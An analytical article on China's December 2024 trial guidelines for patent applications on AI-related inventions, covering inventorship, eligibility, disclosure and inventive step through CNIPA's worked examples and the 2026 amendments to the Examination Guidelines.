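# China's Trial Guidelines on Patent Applications for AI-Related Inventions (December 2024)

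## The guidance and its four kinds of AI invention

On 31 December 2024 the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), which examines and grants Chinese patents, published the *人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）*, roughly "Guidelines for Patent Applications for AI-Related Inventions (Trial Implementation)". The first of its six chapters sorts these applications into four kinds and lists the legal questions they raise. The other five cover who can be an inventor, what is eligible for a patent, how much an applicant must disclose, how far an invention must go beyond existing knowledge, and ethics. The text is a little over 13,000 Chinese characters long. Much of it consists of example applications, and CNIPA analyses most of these and reaches a conclusion.

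In its explanatory note, *关于《人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（试行）》的说明* (2024), CNIPA classes the trial guidance as policy interpretation within the existing patent framework. The guidance creates no new law. CNIPA intends it to help applicants understand current examination policy and write better applications.

The trial guidance ranks below three other documents. The Patent Law, at the top, sets out what can and cannot be patented. The Implementing Regulations fill in the law's details, and below them the Examination Guidelines serve as CNIPA's binding manual for its examiners. In China IP Law Update's *China’s National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025), Aaron Wininger, who directs China intellectual property work at the law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, likens that manual to the one US patent examiners use. Writers in English tend to call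 both the manual and the trial guidance "the Guidelines", but only the manual binds examiners. If an examiner rejects an application on a point that the trial guidance covers, the ground should still be an article of the Patent Law, and the applicant has to argue about that article.

A patent application's claims are the numbered statements that define what the patent would protect, and its description explains how the invention works. Prior art is whatever the public knew before the filing date. One of CNIPA's examples is an electron microscope that uses AI to sharpen its images. A claim might list the parts of the microscope and the sharpening step. The description would have to explain the sharpening well enough for a "skilled person", the imagined ordinary specialist in the field, to carry it out. The prior art would include every microscope and sharpening method already public, and the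 applicant would need to show an inventive step, meaning that the claimed combination was not obvious to the skilled person.

### A week for comments

CNIPA released a draft on 6 December 2024 and asked for comments before 13 December, according to Schwegman's *CNIPA Releases Draft Guidelines for Patent Applications for Artificial Intelligence-Related Inventions* (2024). CNIPA released the final text on 31 December.

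In China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Issues Guidelines for Patent Applications*, Wininger took the one-week comment window as a sign that CNIPA did not really want comments. He also wrote that it contravened the agency's own procedural rules, which set a minimum of 30 days, though he noted that those rules had not yet taken effect. The procedural complaint seems to fail, both because the rules were not yet in force and because they govern how CNIPA makes regulations. By CNIPA's description, the trial guidance is not a regulation.

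The complaint about motive is harder to dismiss. CNIPA's answer, in effect, is that it had consulted earlier. It describes a survey of what innovators needed, a dedicated working group, several rounds of meetings with AI companies, patent agencies and scholars during the drafting, and then repeated advice from experts inside and outside the agency. That may well be a better way to get useful input than an open call in December. But the final note repeats this account word for word from *关于《人工智能相关发明专利申请指引（征求意见稿）》的说明*, the note released with the draft, so it contains nothing about who commented during the public week or what CNIPA did with the comments.

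The passage on moving a known model to a new use changed in those last weeks. In the draft, as Schwegman translates it, the model moves from one "technical field" to another. In the final version, it moves from one "scenario" to another. It is unclear whether a commenter asked for the change.

CNIPA consulted more extensively when it changed the binding manual a few months later. It took public comments on that draft for about six and a half weeks, from 30 April to 15 June 2025, and held further written consultations and meetings on the points that drew most attention, according to its *「専利審査指南」の改正に関する説明* (2025), a note available in Japanese translation. CNIPA most likely saw the trial guidance as an explanation of its own practice, which needed little public consultation.

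### Two questions, four kinds

The trial guidance lists four kinds of AI invention. CNIPA explains the logic behind them in its *常见问题解答* (FAQ) on the document, starting from the role AI plays. AI either is a component of the invention or took part in making it.

Where AI is a component, CNIPA distinguishes two kinds of invention by what the applicant wants to protect. The first is the model or algorithm itself, such as a new network structure or a way of compressing or training a model. CNIPA's broad concept of an AI algorithm covers "advanced statistical and mathematical model forms" (in China IP Law Update's translation), including deep learning, fuzzy logic and genetic algorithms. The second is a use of the model in a product or method, such as the microscope, a speech recogniser or a system that mines data for patterns. The possible fields include transport, medicine, education and finance.

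When AI takes part in making an invention, the classification depends on whether a human contributed substantially. If so, the invention is AI-assisted, and CNIPA compares the AI's role to that of an information processor or a drawing tool. Its example is a new drug compound that resulted from using AI to identify binding sites on a particular protein. Without a substantial human contribution, the invention is AI-generated, and the example is a food container that an AI system designed on its own.

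The drug and the microscope show why CNIPA needs both halves of the scheme. The drug is an ordinary molecule with no AI in it, so an examiner can judge it by the usual standards for molecules. Because the microscope contains AI, the examiner has to decide how to treat an algorithm in the claim, whether a person or an AI came up with the invention.

It also means that the kinds can overlap, though CNIPA does not mention this. What an invention contains is separate from how it came about. If an engineer uses an AI system to work out a better way of compressing neural networks, the invention belongs in both halves and would have to satisfy both the rules on algorithms and the rule on inventors.

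The legal questions CNIPA raises depend on the kind of invention. Inventorship is an issue for AI-assisted and AI-generated inventions. Claims to an AI model raise questions of eligibility and disclosure, claims to an application of AI also raise inventive step, and ethical questions can arise with any kind. CNIPA devotes nine pages to eligibility and one to inventors.

### Who can be an inventor

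The rule on that page is that every inventor named in a Chinese patent document must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Article 14 of the Implementing Regulations defines an inventor as someone who made a creative contribution to the substantive features of the invention. The ban on naming an AI comes from the Examination Guidelines and predates the trial guidance. CNIPA's *《专利审查指南修改草案（征求意见稿）》修改对照表* (2025), a side-by-side comparison of existing and proposed wording, shows the ban in the version of the Guidelines that took effect on 20 January 2024.

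The trial guidance adds a reason why AI systems cannot be inventors. An inventor has a property right to income from the invention and a personal right to have their name on it. Both are civil rights, which only a civil subject (an entity that civil law recognises as able to hold rights) can have. CNIPA points to China's Civil Code, which recognises natural persons, legal persons (such as companies) and unincorporated organisations as civil subjects. AI systems are not on the list, so they cannot hold an inventor's rights.

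This argument does not fully justify the rule. A company is a civil subject and can own a patent, yet the Examination Guidelines also forbid naming a company as an inventor. Civil standing is therefore necessary but not enough, because an inventor must also be an individual. If Chinese lawmakers ever gave AI systems a legal status like that of companies, CNIPA's stated reason would no longer apply, but the ban would remain. CNIPA does allow that the law could change, writing that AI systems cannot "currently" hold civil rights.

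The rule for AI-assisted inventions is clear in principle. The people who made the creative contribution are the inventors, and the AI is a tool. CNIPA uses "substantial contribution" by a human to sort the kinds of invention, and "creative contribution" to the "substantive features" to define the inventor. It seems to treat these as the same threshold, but never says how much a person must do to meet it. In the drug example, it does not describe what the chemists did apart from using AI to find the binding sites. If someone sets a design problem, has a model produce two hundred candidates and picks the one that works, one could argue from the text either way about whether that person is an inventor. The guidelines give no example of such a case, which is strange for a document that teaches mostly by example.

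Apart from the definition, all CNIPA says about the food container is that AI cannot have the status of inventor in China's present legal context. It does not say whether the container can be patented. Together, the rules suggest that it can't, since an application has to name a natural person who contributed creatively and here there is none. CNIPA also doesn't say what should happen if the owner of the AI system applies in their own name, as most owners surely would.

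The 2026 amendment, which CNIPA made to the Examination Guidelines by Order No. 84 in November 2025, partly fills this gap. The *国家知识产权局关于修改《专利审查指南》的决定* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, requires applicants to give identity details for every inventor and ensure they are true. Applicants may not enter a false inventor, so an owner who signs as the designer of a container they had no part in designing is breaking a binding rule. The Guidelines now also state that "individual" means a natural person, and they keep the ban on naming an AI as an inventor.

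Enforcement is weaker. Under the same amendment, examiners generally do not check whether the people named on the form meet the definition of an inventor unless there is evidence that they do not. In the container case, it is hard to see where that evidence would come from other than the owner. An owner who does not say that a machine did all the work will probably never be questioned about it. This gives applicants a reason to keep quiet, which is a poor incentive in a system where, as CNIPA says in discussing AI's "black box" problem, they get protection in exchange for disclosure.

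### Since the trial guidance

CNIPA has since added parts of the trial guidance to the binding manual. Besides the inventor rules, the 2026 amendment introduced an example about counting ships that first appeared in the trial guidance, fuller requirements for describing AI models, and examples of applications that fail on legal or moral grounds. CNIPA says it chose issues that examiners urgently needed to settle and on which opinion was already fairly mature and consistent. These did not include whether an AI-generated invention can be patented.

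At a press conference in Beijing on 29 July 2026, CNIPA's deputy head, Rui Wenbiao, said that the agency would revise the trial guidance in due course, as Ma reported in *中国国家知识产权局：将指导建设人工智能领域专利池* (2026). Rui also said that it would look further into whether AI-generated output is patentable, who could apply for such a patent and what the patent could protect. The food container raises roughly the same questions. Rui gave no date for the revision and did not indicate what the answers might be. Until then, the December 2024 text still applies, read together with the amended manual.

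Rui said in July that patents in AI, the internet, cloud computing, big data and related technologies made up 16.5 percent of all valid Chinese invention patents, and China Daily's *China's IP strategy adapts to AI era* (2026) repeated the figure. The State Council, China's cabinet, has an intellectual property plan for 2026–30 that would begin protection at the start of research, with early ownership rules for algorithms and data sets.

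CNIPA is also writing guidance for individual industries. On 6 December 2026 it released guidance on AI combined with brain-computer interfaces, which link the central nervous system of a person or an animal directly to outside hardware and software. The guidance belongs to a series on "AI+" emerging and future industries, according to Yicai's *聚焦“人工智能+”脑机接口 国家知识产权局发布专利申请指引* (2026), and like the trial guidance it explains how examiners apply existing law. It covers five legal questions. Two of them, ethics and sufficient disclosure, also appear in the 2024 guidance. The other three arise because the inventions work on living bodies. They are whether the applicant is in fact claiming an animal variety, a method of diagnosing or treating disease, or a method of surgery.

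## Eligibility: a chip, a food-safety forecast and an economic index

To be eligible, a claim must satisfy two articles of the Patent Law. Article 25 bars patents on rules and methods for mental activities, which CNIPA describes as rules that guide how people think, express themselves, judge and remember. Abstract mathematics is the standard example. Article 2 requires a technical solution, meaning a set of technical means that use laws of nature to solve a technical problem and produce a technical effect. Examiners usually apply Article 25 first and consider Article 2 only if the claim passes, according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025).

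Article 25 is easy to satisfy on paper, and most of the difficulty with eligibility lies in Article 2. Under Article 25, a claim as a whole is no longer a mental rule if its body contains a technical feature alongside the mathematics. Norton Rose Fulbright describes a slightly stricter practice, in which a claim that mentions a field of application must also show what the algorithm does there.

### One loss function, three drafts

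An engineer might find a better loss function, the formula that measures how far a neural network's answers are from the right ones. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce this error. With a better formula, the network may need fewer rounds of training.

In a first draft, the engineer claims a method of training a general neural network with the improved loss function so that training converges faster. The claim doesn't specify a machine or a kind of data. CNIPA's trial guidance uses this example and treats it as an abstract mathematical algorithm, which fails under Article 25. The Examination Guidelines contain a similar example, a method that adds training samples from related classification tasks when the main task has too few. The method addresses overfitting, where a model matches its few samples too closely and does badly on new ones, but CNIPA still rejects it because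 the samples, the labels and the finished model have no link to any field of application.

The engineer then claims a computer system with a memory that stores instructions and a processor that reads them and trains the network with the same loss function. Memory and processor are technical features, so Article 25 no longer excludes the claim. But in the trial guidance CNIPA rejects it under Article 2, calling the two components conventional carriers for the algorithm. CNIPA does not regard optimising the training of a network as a technical problem, or more efficient training as an improvement in the computer's internal performance.

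To fix an ineligible claim to network training, CNIPA suggests adding features of a distributed system, in which many computing nodes share the work. These features might cover how the system allocates resources among the nodes and how the nodes exchange information. They must have a specific technical connection with the training algorithm. The claim then reflects better hardware performance during training, which CNIPA accepts as a technical effect.

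CNIPA does not apply this repair to the loss function itself, and whether it would work there depends on the formula. The engineer has a good case if the old loss function made each node wait for results from all the others and the new one lets each node work from its own data, because the formula then changes how the nodes exchange data. If the formula would do the same thing on a single laptop, the nodes are just more carriers, and the claim should fail like the second draft.

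The engineer can add only features that the original application disclosed, so this repair is unavailable if the application did not mention distributed training. The repair also narrows the patent, because a competitor could use the same loss function on one machine without infringing it.

In its FAQ, CNIPA considers a claim that adds an AI chip to run the algorithm. If the chip appears only in the claim's title and the rest is mathematics, the applicant is in substance still claiming the mathematics, and the claim fails under Article 25. Including the chip in the body gets the claim past Article 25, but the examiner must still assess under Article 2 how the chip relates to the algorithm. If the algorithm would run the same way on any other processor, specifying an AI chip helps no more than specifying an ordinary processor. Norton Rose Fulbright advises that arguing the use of specific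 AI hardware, such as a chip, may help. Under Article 2, that seems right only if the applicant can also show how the algorithm and the chip are adapted to each other.

The 2026 amendment takes the same approach to titles in the related field of bitstreams, the form in which compressed video is transmitted. If an applicant claims a "method of generating a bitstream" but describes only the bitstream's contents, CNIPA treats the claim as a mental rule.

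### Three ways to be technical

The trial guidance describes three situations in which a claim is a technical solution, which CNIPA presents as examples rather than a complete list. All three come from the Examination Guidelines, so an applicant can cite binding text for each. The 2026 amendment renumbered that text without changing it.

An algorithm can qualify by processing data with a definite technical meaning. CNIPA gives the example of a neural network that recognises and classifies images, and elsewhere adds text, audio and video. The processing steps must also be closely related to the technical problem. The Examination Guidelines give a fuller example, in which a convolutional neural network can handle only images of one fixed size. The inventor adds a step called horizontal pooling to the training, and the trained network can then recognise images of any size. CNIPA finds the training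 method eligible because the claim sets out how each step treats the image data.

This may be an easier way for the engineer to make the invention eligible than using distributed nodes. If the new loss function helps a network tell objects apart in photographs, the engineer can state that in the claim and explain how. The claim would then protect the formula's use on images but not, for example, on speech.

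The second situation is a specific technical connection between the algorithm and the computer's internal structure. CNIPA uses this term for cases where a designer adjusts the computer's architecture to support an algorithm, adapts the algorithm to particular hardware, or does both. The hardware has to perform better as a result, for example by storing or transmitting less data or by processing data faster.

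The trial guidance illustrates this with a method for compressing a neural network to run on a memristor accelerator. A memristor is an electronic component that holds an adjustable resistance. A grid of memristors can store a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and multiply by them in place. Without compression, the network uses too much of this hardware and too much power.

The method first prunes the network by removing weights it can do without. Removing them one at a time would leave gaps scattered across the grid and free up little hardware, so the method removes them in blocks sized to match the actual memristor array. The remaining network then has a regular pattern that fits the array. Next, the method rounds the weights to powers of two, such as ¼, ½ or 1, so the converters that turn the array's analogue signals into digital numbers can be less precise. The rounding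 also reduces total power consumption because fewer memristors have low resistance, and those let through the most current.

The hardware matters to CNIPA because its parameters constrain the algorithm. An array of a different size would need different pruning. The engineer's loss function does not depend on a machine in this way.

The hardware doesn't have to change for CNIPA to find a specific technical connection. CNIPA illustrates this with a training method carried over from the Examination Guidelines. A single processor may be fastest for a small data set, because dividing up the work takes time, while splitting the data among several processors may be faster for a large one. Whenever the size of the training data changes, the method calculates how long each of several preset schemes would take and trains with the fastest. CNIPA finds the connection because matching the scheme to the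 data makes the hardware perform better.

The third situation covers AI that finds correlations in large amounts of data from a particular field. CNIPA writes that training a model to turn inputs into outputs is a technical means only if the correlation between them follows laws of nature. The claim must therefore name the indicators that go into the model and the result that comes out. An applicant answering an objection should explain why the correlation follows laws of nature and not just principles of economics or management.

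CNIPA's eligible example is a method for forecasting food-safety risks. The method extracts pairs of entities from records of past incidents. These entities can be ingredients, foods or harmful substances found in testing. It links each pair by a relation, such as a hazard level or an intervention, and adds a time stamp. The resulting four-part facts form a network called a knowledge graph. A neural network trained on the graph then forecasts the risk at a chosen time.

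Earlier methods used a static graph, which ignored how food changes over time. CNIPA bases the forecast's eligibility on those changes. Microbes multiply in stored food and some ingredients react with each other, so the link between time and risk is biological and chemical.

The ineligible example is a neural network that predicts a region's economic prosperity index from economic data and electricity consumption. CNIPA reasons that economic laws, rather than natural laws, govern the correlation between these inputs and the index, so the method uses no technical means. The Examination Guidelines have an older version of the example, in which a computer uses cluster analysis and other statistics to sort economic indicators into leading, coincident and lagging ones. That version is also ineligible, so using a neural network does not change the result.

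### Two kinds of faster training

The loss function and the choice of training scheme both make training faster, but CNIPA finds a technical effect only in the choice of training scheme. The reason must be that a better loss function reduces the number of calculations, which it would do on any machine or even on paper. Choosing between one processor and several only makes sense for machines, and it saves time by using them better.

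That distinction is workable, and there is a good reason to draw one. A patent on the loss function alone would cover everyone who trains a network with that formula, for any purpose, which comes close to owning a piece of mathematics. But CNIPA doesn't give this reason. It says that the loss function "only" improves the efficiency of model training, which doesn't explain why a similar saving is technical when it comes from scheduling. If a loss function halves the number of training rounds, and each round takes the same processor time as before, it also halves the total processor time. For a large model, that could easily be worth more than a better choice of processors.

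The eligible method estimates a few running times and picks the shortest. Calling it trivial is a weaker objection, because a simple method can be technical and obviousness is a question for inventive step.

A claim could also combine the two examples. For example, a method might store five loss functions and, for each new data set, choose the one that trains fastest on the available processors. This method has the structure of the eligible example and the content of the ineligible one, and CNIPA's text could support either answer. The most sensible test would be whether the choice depends on the hardware. If the same loss function is fastest on every processor, the hardware plays no part in the invention.

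### Coupons and the laws of nature

The line between natural and economic laws is harder to defend, and the best evidence against it is in the Examination Guidelines. One example (number 8 since January 2026) is a method for predicting which shoppers will use which electronic coupons. It sorts the coupons by type, collects data on what users browse, search for and buy, and trains a model on that data. CNIPA reasons that long browsing, many searches and frequent coupon use indicate a strong tendency to use coupons of that type. It states that this correlation follows laws of nature and finds the method eligible.

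Example 12 in the same manual describes a neural network that predicts tomorrow's price of a financial product from its past daily prices. The network is ineligible because prices follow economic laws and, in CNIPA's view, past prices do not determine future ones.

Coupon use doesn't obviously follow a law of nature. If economic and social laws exist, they surely include regularities in how people shop. CNIPA's remark about past prices suggests a different criterion, whether the correlation is reliable. On that view, browsing predicts coupon use fairly well, but past prices don't reliably predict future ones. This doesn't explain the treatment of the economic index, however, because electricity consumption should track economic activity fairly well, partly for the physical reason that factories and trains need electricity to run.

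How an applicant frames the problem also seems to matter. CNIPA describes the coupon method as solving the technical problem of analysing users' tendencies more accurately. In another Guidelines example, a computer gives customers cash vouchers based on how much they spend, and CNIPA rejects the method because encouraging people to spend is not a technical problem. Yet merchants send out coupons for much the same reason. An applicant could just as well describe the economic index as a more accurate analysis of regional data.

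In the trial guidance, CNIPA excludes correlations that *only* economic or social laws govern. The word "only" matters because many real data sets reflect both natural and social causes. The food-safety records include interventions, and contamination presumably depends on careless suppliers as well as microbes, yet CNIPA finds enough natural law in them. If one natural process is sufficient, the physics of electricity use might make the economic index eligible too, but CNIPA rejects the index in both documents without discussing this.

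The coupon example still binds examiners, because the 2026 amendment only renumbered it. Its absence from the trial guidance might otherwise suggest that CNIPA has become less sure of it. Applicants with a model of consumer behaviour have good reason to cite the example, while those with a market forecast should expect a rejection. It is hard to find a principle in either document that explains the difference.

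### A critic and a court

Wen Tingting, a doctoral researcher at Jinan University, argues for a looser eligibility standard in *人工智能大模型時代算法的專利保護* (2025), an article on patent protection for algorithms in the age of large AI models. Wen reasons that algorithms are increasingly general-purpose and used across fields. The engineer's loss function is a good example, since each repair ties it to a machine or a kind of data that has little to do with the function's value. Wen also warns that relying on trade secrets instead would make algorithms more opaque and innovation more expensive.

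Loosening eligibility alone would bring back the worry about owning mathematics. Wen proposes to address this with a statutory licence for general-purpose algorithms, under which the law itself would permit others to use them. Wen would also make explainability part of what patent applicants must disclose. This is a more serious proposal than only loosening eligibility, but CNIPA could hardly adopt it in guidance that only explains existing law, because a statutory licence would presumably need legislation.

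The closest recent court ruling concerns blockchain rather than AI. The Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court considered a patent application for a fault-tolerant consensus method, which lets the computers in a network agree on a shared record even if some of them fail. According to the Japanese translation in Kangxin's *最高人民法院知的財産権法廷裁判要旨要約 2025（一）*, the court noted that a blockchain is itself a data structure, but that a blockchain algorithm can be eligible if it addresses a specific application and combines distributed networks, consensus algorithms and cryptography into a complete solution. The algorithm's steps must also directly reflect the use of natural laws to solve a specific technical problem, with a technical effect. The court released its summary of the ruling on 22 April 2026, along with 158 others from cases it concluded in 2025, as China IP Law Update's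 *Supreme People’s Court Releases the Summary of Judgments* (2026) reported.

The requirement about natural laws closely follows the wording of the Examination Guidelines, so the court appears to accept CNIPA's basic test. The ruling also gives some support to the engineer's third draft, because the distributed network was part of what made the solution technical. It does not help with a loss function on an ordinary computer, and the digest does not cover economic laws. None of the ten typical re-examination and invalidation cases that CNIPA selected from 2025, which Mondaq summarises, was decided on whether an AI invention was eligible.

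## Disclosure and inventive step: predicting cancer, counting ships, grading scrap steel

Article 26 of the Patent Law requires a description clear and complete enough for a skilled person to carry out the invention. CNIPA adds in the trial guidelines that someone who follows the description must be able to solve the technical problem and get the expected effect.

AI models make this requirement harder to meet because they are "black boxes". By this, CNIPA means that the reasoning between a model's input and output is hard to explain, and that people who use the same model with the same settings may still struggle to get the expected result.

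The required disclosure depends on what is new about the invention. For a new training method, CNIPA generally expects the application to describe the algorithm and its steps. For a new model, it expects the necessary modules, layers or connections, and an accurate description of what the model does. If the new part is applying a model to a particular field, the applicant should explain how the model fits the field, what the input and output data are and, where necessary, why they are correlated.

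Applicants do not have to disclose a model's weights, code or training dataset. CNIPA asks for experimental data only where necessary, and also accepts reasoned analysis as evidence of what a new model achieves. A competitor who reads the patent therefore learns the method but does not get the main thing needed to reproduce the model, so the guidelines do little to fix the reproducibility problem that CNIPA had raised.

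The 2026 amendment made most of this binding and slightly stricter. Applicants who build or train a model must now generally disclose the parameters that training requires. CNIPA presumably means settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and not the weights themselves. Applicants who use a model in a particular field must generally present its inputs and outputs to show how they are related. This requirement no longer applies only "where necessary".

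### A face network and a cancer test

The amendment gives a method for generating features from a photograph of a face as an example of sufficient disclosure. A convolutional neural network, which finds patterns by passing small filters over an image, divides the photograph into regions, and other networks extract features from each region. The first network contains a module that locates the regions, but the applicant does not specify where in the network the module goes. CNIPA accepts this because both the network and the module are well known, and a skilled person would know that the module works equally well as the first layer or a middle one.

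The other example is a method for predicting malignant tumours from routine blood tests and a photograph of the person's face without make-up. The applicant says it will be more accurate than tumour markers, which are substances whose levels can suggest cancer but can't confirm it or rule it out. CNIPA finds the disclosure insufficient. The blood tests cover dozens of indicators, and the applicant says only that the model may use some or all of them. It is uncertain whether facial features have any link to cancer, except for a few tumours such as skin cancer of the face. The applicant also provides no data showing that the model is more accurate than tumour markers, or even that it clearly does better than chance.

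The missing validation data seem to matter most, because without them nobody can tell from the application whether the cancer model would work. Good results would also have largely answered the doubt about faces. Leaving the list of indicators open isn't so different from leaving the position of the face module open, since a skilled person could feed every indicator into a learning algorithm and let training decide their weights.

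In its analysis, CNIPA faults the applicant for not showing a *causal* relationship between the inputs and the prediction, but the trial guidelines require only a correlation, which is what such a model learns. This is worrying because few medical prediction models would pass if examiners took "causal" literally.

A real application failed in a similar way in July 2023. The payment company Alipay wanted to patent a system that used models trained on people's brainwaves and purchase histories to help control online payments. According to *AI Is Magical But NOT Magic! Be Specific In Your AI Patents!* (Liu, 2025), Alipay argued that the models were generic and that any skilled person could reproduce them. CNIPA's re-examination panel replied that the application did not specify which properties of the brainwaves to collect, such as amplitude or frequency, and had no experimental data to show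 whether brainwaves and payments were correlated.

Liu, who writes for the patent firm Eagle IP, agrees with the panel about the data but doubts that traditional disclosure standards suit black-box models. Those standards assume that an inventor can explain the mechanism, but even a model's developers may not fully understand it. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Prosecuting AI-related patents in China* raises the same conflict. However, CNIPA mostly requires applicants to describe how to build the model and give some reason to believe that the method works, which they can do even if nobody fully understands the model. The objection would be stronger if CNIPA required them to explain why a trained model gives a particular answer.

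Applicants need to have their evidence ready before filing, because CNIPA judges disclosure by the description and claims as originally filed. Liu expects the disclosure standard for AI to move closer to that of the life sciences, where experimental data are vital, and the cancer example suggests that it already has for medical AI.

### When the algorithm counts

Alipay's argument also shows how meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. An applicant who relies on a generic model has less to explain, but also less that could be inventive. The examiner had rejected Alipay's claims for lack of inventive step before the panel turned to disclosure.

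To assess inventive step, an examiner compares the claim with the closest prior art, identifies the differences and works out what technical problem they solve. The examiner then asks whether the prior art as a whole would have prompted a skilled person to make those changes. In an AI invention the differences often lie entirely in the algorithm, so the assessment depends heavily on whether the examiner counts algorithmic features.

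Algorithmic features count toward inventive step if they and the technical features "functionally support and interact with each other", as *Outline of Patent Applications for AI-related Inventions in China* (Yu and Yang, 2025) translates the test. CNIPA defines this as a close combination in which the algorithmic and technical features together form the means of solving a technical problem and produce a technical effect. The examiner then assesses them as a whole. Otherwise the examiner may disregard the algorithm, which often leaves only an ordinary computer or sensor.

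One example in the trial guidelines is a method for detecting when a humanoid robot is about to fall. The prior art already combined readings from several sensors to judge the robot's stability. The applicant adds a particular fuzzy-logic procedure, which reasons with degrees of stability instead of a yes or no. CNIPA counts the procedure toward inventive step because it turns data on posture, balance and walking phase into a basis for correcting the robot's posture. CNIPA finds the method inventive because no earlier document disclosed the procedure or this use of it.

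An algorithm also counts toward inventive step if it has a specific technical connection with the computer's internal structure. The trial guidelines give the example of a neural network for a small FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The FPGA in this example handles only low-precision numbers. The applicant trains the network at higher precision and then fine-tunes it at the chip's precision. This makes the network about as accurate as one that uses floating-point numbers, which take more computing resources. CNIPA finds the solution inventive because nothing in the prior art suggested the fine-tuning step.

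### From fruit to ships

Many AI patent applications involve using a known model for a new purpose. Under CNIPA's trial guidelines, examiners should then weigh how close the old and new settings are, whether the prior art suggests the transfer, how hard the transfer is, whether it involves overcoming technical difficulties, and whether it has an unexpected technical effect.

Both documents apply this to counting ships. In the 2026 amendment's version, the applicant collects pictures of ships, marks each ship's position and outline, and divides the pictures into a training set and a test set. The applicant then trains a deep-learning model on the training set and multiplies the model's result by a preset error parameter to get the number of ships. A prior-art document discloses the same steps for counting fruit on trees. CNIPA accepts that ships and fruit differ in appearance, size and surroundings,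 but finds no inventive step because the applicant did not change the training or the model to deal with those differences.

The applicant could object that training on different data produces a different model, with different weights and the ability to do something the fruit model can't. CNIPA answers in the trial guidance that the new data differ only in meaning, and that this difference does not constrain the design of the algorithm.

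That seems right, because inventive step depends on what a skilled person would have thought to do. Anyone who knew the fruit method and wanted to count ships would label pictures of ships, run the same training, and expect it to work. If new data were enough for an inventive step, the first person to put pictures of cattle through a standard training process could patent counting cattle.

The reasoning is less convincing when the main difficulty is obtaining the data. Suppose nobody had managed to label ships in radar images taken during storms, and an applicant found a way. In the trial guidelines, CNIPA looks for technical difficulties overcome in adjusting the model's training method, parameters, configuration or similar elements, but doesn't mention difficulties in obtaining data. This applicant would do better to claim the labelling method itself, or to show that the trained model has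 an unexpected effect.

Different data can still support an inventive step as part of a larger change. National Law Review's *CNIPA Publishes Compilation of Key Points of Decisions* (2025) translates CNIPA's summaries of typical cases from 2024. In one, CNIPA recognised an inventive step in an image-processing method where a new setting had led to substantial differences in the training data, the inputs and outputs, and the choice of model, and the method solved a different technical problem. CNIPA found no inventive step in a method for checking orthodontic appliances by computer, where the applicant had merely added the usual medical factors to a known kind of simulation.

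The amended ship example also shows the risk of drafting claims too generically. CNIPA notes that the claims show no change to the training method or the model's layers. Under another part of the amendment, examiners disregard a contribution that appears in the description but not in the claims. An application would therefore still fail if an engineer had redesigned the network to cope with glare on the water but claimed only the generic steps.

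### Scrap steel

The 2026 amendment pairs the ship-counting example with an invention that passes the inventive-step test. Scrap yards grade steel by the average size of the pieces, but the pieces overlap in disordered heaps, so grading by hand is slow and inaccurate. The applicant trains a convolutional network to grade the steel from pictures. An earlier document described using such a network to recognise *types* of scrap, such as offcuts from stamping.

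The claim details the unusual layer structure of the applicant's network. The network extracts colour and edges through three branches. The first has one pooling layer, which condenses the image data. The second has two convolutional layers and the third has four. The network combines their outputs and extracts texture through three more branches, with zero, two and three convolutional layers. It uses more than three branches to find how edges and textures relate.

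CNIPA reasons that the network must recognise the shape and thickness of overlapping pieces, and that the applicant changed its branches and layers for this purpose. The changes make grading more accurate, so they count towards inventive step. No other document disclosed them, they were not common knowledge, and nothing in the prior art pointed towards them, so the method is inventive.

The steel method passes and the ship method fails because only the steel applicant changed the model to solve a problem that the new task created. The distance between the old and new uses does not explain the results, since grading scrap steel is much closer to sorting scrap steel than counting ships is to counting fruit.

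The rule is sensible, but the example makes it look easier to apply than it is. CNIPA cites no measurements showing that this structure grades steel better than the earlier one, or that the number of layers makes a difference. Engineers routinely try several structures and keep the one that performs best. CNIPA says these changes were not common knowledge, but does not discuss whether a skilled person could have found them by ordinary trial and error.

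An applicant could exploit this by adding a few layers to the ship counter and calling them an adaptation to ships. The amendment offers some protection, since features that do not help to solve the technical problem generally do not support inventive step, even if they are in the claim. CNIPA gives the example of a camera whose invention lies in its shutter control. After an objection, the applicant adds the shape of the housing, the size of the screen and the position of the battery compartment, but none of these counts toward inventive step. An examiner can easily see that a battery compartment has nothing to do with a shutter, but without test results would find it much harder to tell whether a fourth convolutional layer helps to count ships.

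Honest applicants may get a patent that competitors can avoid by using a somewhat different layer structure, because the claim has to include the layer structure if that is what makes the method inventive.

### Has the bar risen?

Some practitioners think the amendment makes inventive step harder to show. Marks & Clerk's *AI inventiveness under China’s amended Patent Examination Guidelines* concludes that the new approach is often stricter in practice and raises the bar for adapted models. Kilpatrick's *China’s Revised Patent Examination Guidelines for AI* also describes a higher bar, under which merely moving a model to a new scenario is not enough.

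They are right that the binding manual is now more explicit, but it is less clear that the outcome of many applications will change. CNIPA had already rejected the ship counter a year earlier in the trial guidance, which it presented as an explanation of existing law, and its 2024 decisions on image processing and orthodontics follow much the same reasoning. Marks & Clerk also expects applicants to need verifiable gains, such as better accuracy. That is good advice, but CNIPA asks for less in its scrap-steel example, where the applicant succeeds without any accuracy figures.

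The firm thinks CNIPA's approach is broadly similar to that of the European Patent Office, which also requires a technical effect, but that CNIPA emphasizes more explicitly how the algorithmic and technical features work together.

### A staffing problem

The last example on inventive step in CNIPA's trial guidelines is the hardest to reconcile with the requirement that an invention solve a technical problem. An online shop has human agents and a chatbot to answer customers, but customers with complaints prefer the humans, who become overloaded. The applicant uses a neural network to analyse the context of each request and divides the work with a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by repeated variation and selection. When the human agents are overloaded, the system automatically sends suitable requests to the chatbot.

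In the closest prior art, customers choose between the chatbot and a human agent. If they choose a human, the chatbot handles the request only when the agents have reached their limit or a queue has formed. CNIPA finds the new system inventive because it distributes requests more sensibly, shortens waiting times and so improves the user experience.

Jiang Tong, who directs examination management at CNIPA's Patent Office, said in November 2025 that the 2023 revision of the Examination Guidelines was the first to make better user experience a factor in inventive step, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA November 2025 Press Conference* (2025). An applicant who relies on user experience must still explain how the technical features, together with the algorithmic or business features that support them, produce the improvement. This drafting rule has been in force since February 2020, and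 CNIPA described it in a submission to the World Intellectual Property Organization.

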